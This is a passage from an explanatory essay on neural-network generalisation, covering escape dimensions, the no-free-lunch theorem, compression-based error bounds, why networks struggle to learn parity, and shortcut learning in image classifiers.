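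Escape dimensions explain how wide networks reach a low training loss, but not why they hold little information, since large networks reach a low loss in the same way when they memorise random labels. The theory does fit the volume explanation in one respect. The outgoing weight of a split unit can be divided between the copies in any proportion, so each solution of the smaller network becomes a line of solutions in the larger one. These extra weights add flat directions, which take few bits to describe. Qiu and colleagues found that larger language models took fewer bits to reach a given loss, which is consistent with this but would not follow from easier optimisation alone.

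### When the data are not simple

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple too. Suppose every one of the 2^128 functions on seven bits is equally likely to be the target. For any input outside the training set, half of the functions that fit the training data output 1 and half output 0. Every learning method therefore gets half of the unseen inputs right on average, whether it favours simple functions or complex ones. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996.

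Goldblum and colleagues restated the no-free-lunch theorem in terms of description length. Like Blier and Ollivier, they proved that a classifier with a short description can't do much better than guessing on a large set of random labels. Nearly all possible lists of labels are as incompressible as random ones, so the theorem averages mostly over problems that nobody can learn.

Labels in real datasets can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues did this for several datasets by training networks and then compressing the networks. They also tested whether a bias built for one kind of data helps with another. They arranged the columns of ordinary tables, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as the pixels of an image, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Convolutional layers detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the position of the pixels had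 no meaning here. The networks still performed well, and the bound on test error computed from their compressed size was close to the measured error. This suggests that data from quite different fields are simple in a similar way, although the tests covered only a small selection of datasets.

"Simple" here has to mean simple for the network, which is different from having a short program. Parity, the function that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, has a very short program, but flipping any single bit changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues' result implies that the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. Ordinary training also failed to learn parity in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, which rules out many short programs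 that would generalise well.

A simple function can also fit the training data by relying on superficial features of the examples, and *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a hard problem probably does so. For example, a network might learn to tell cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. This rule takes fewer bits than one about the animals' shapes. The description-length guarantee holds because the rule works on new photographs from the same collection, but the rule would mislabel a cow photographed on a beach.
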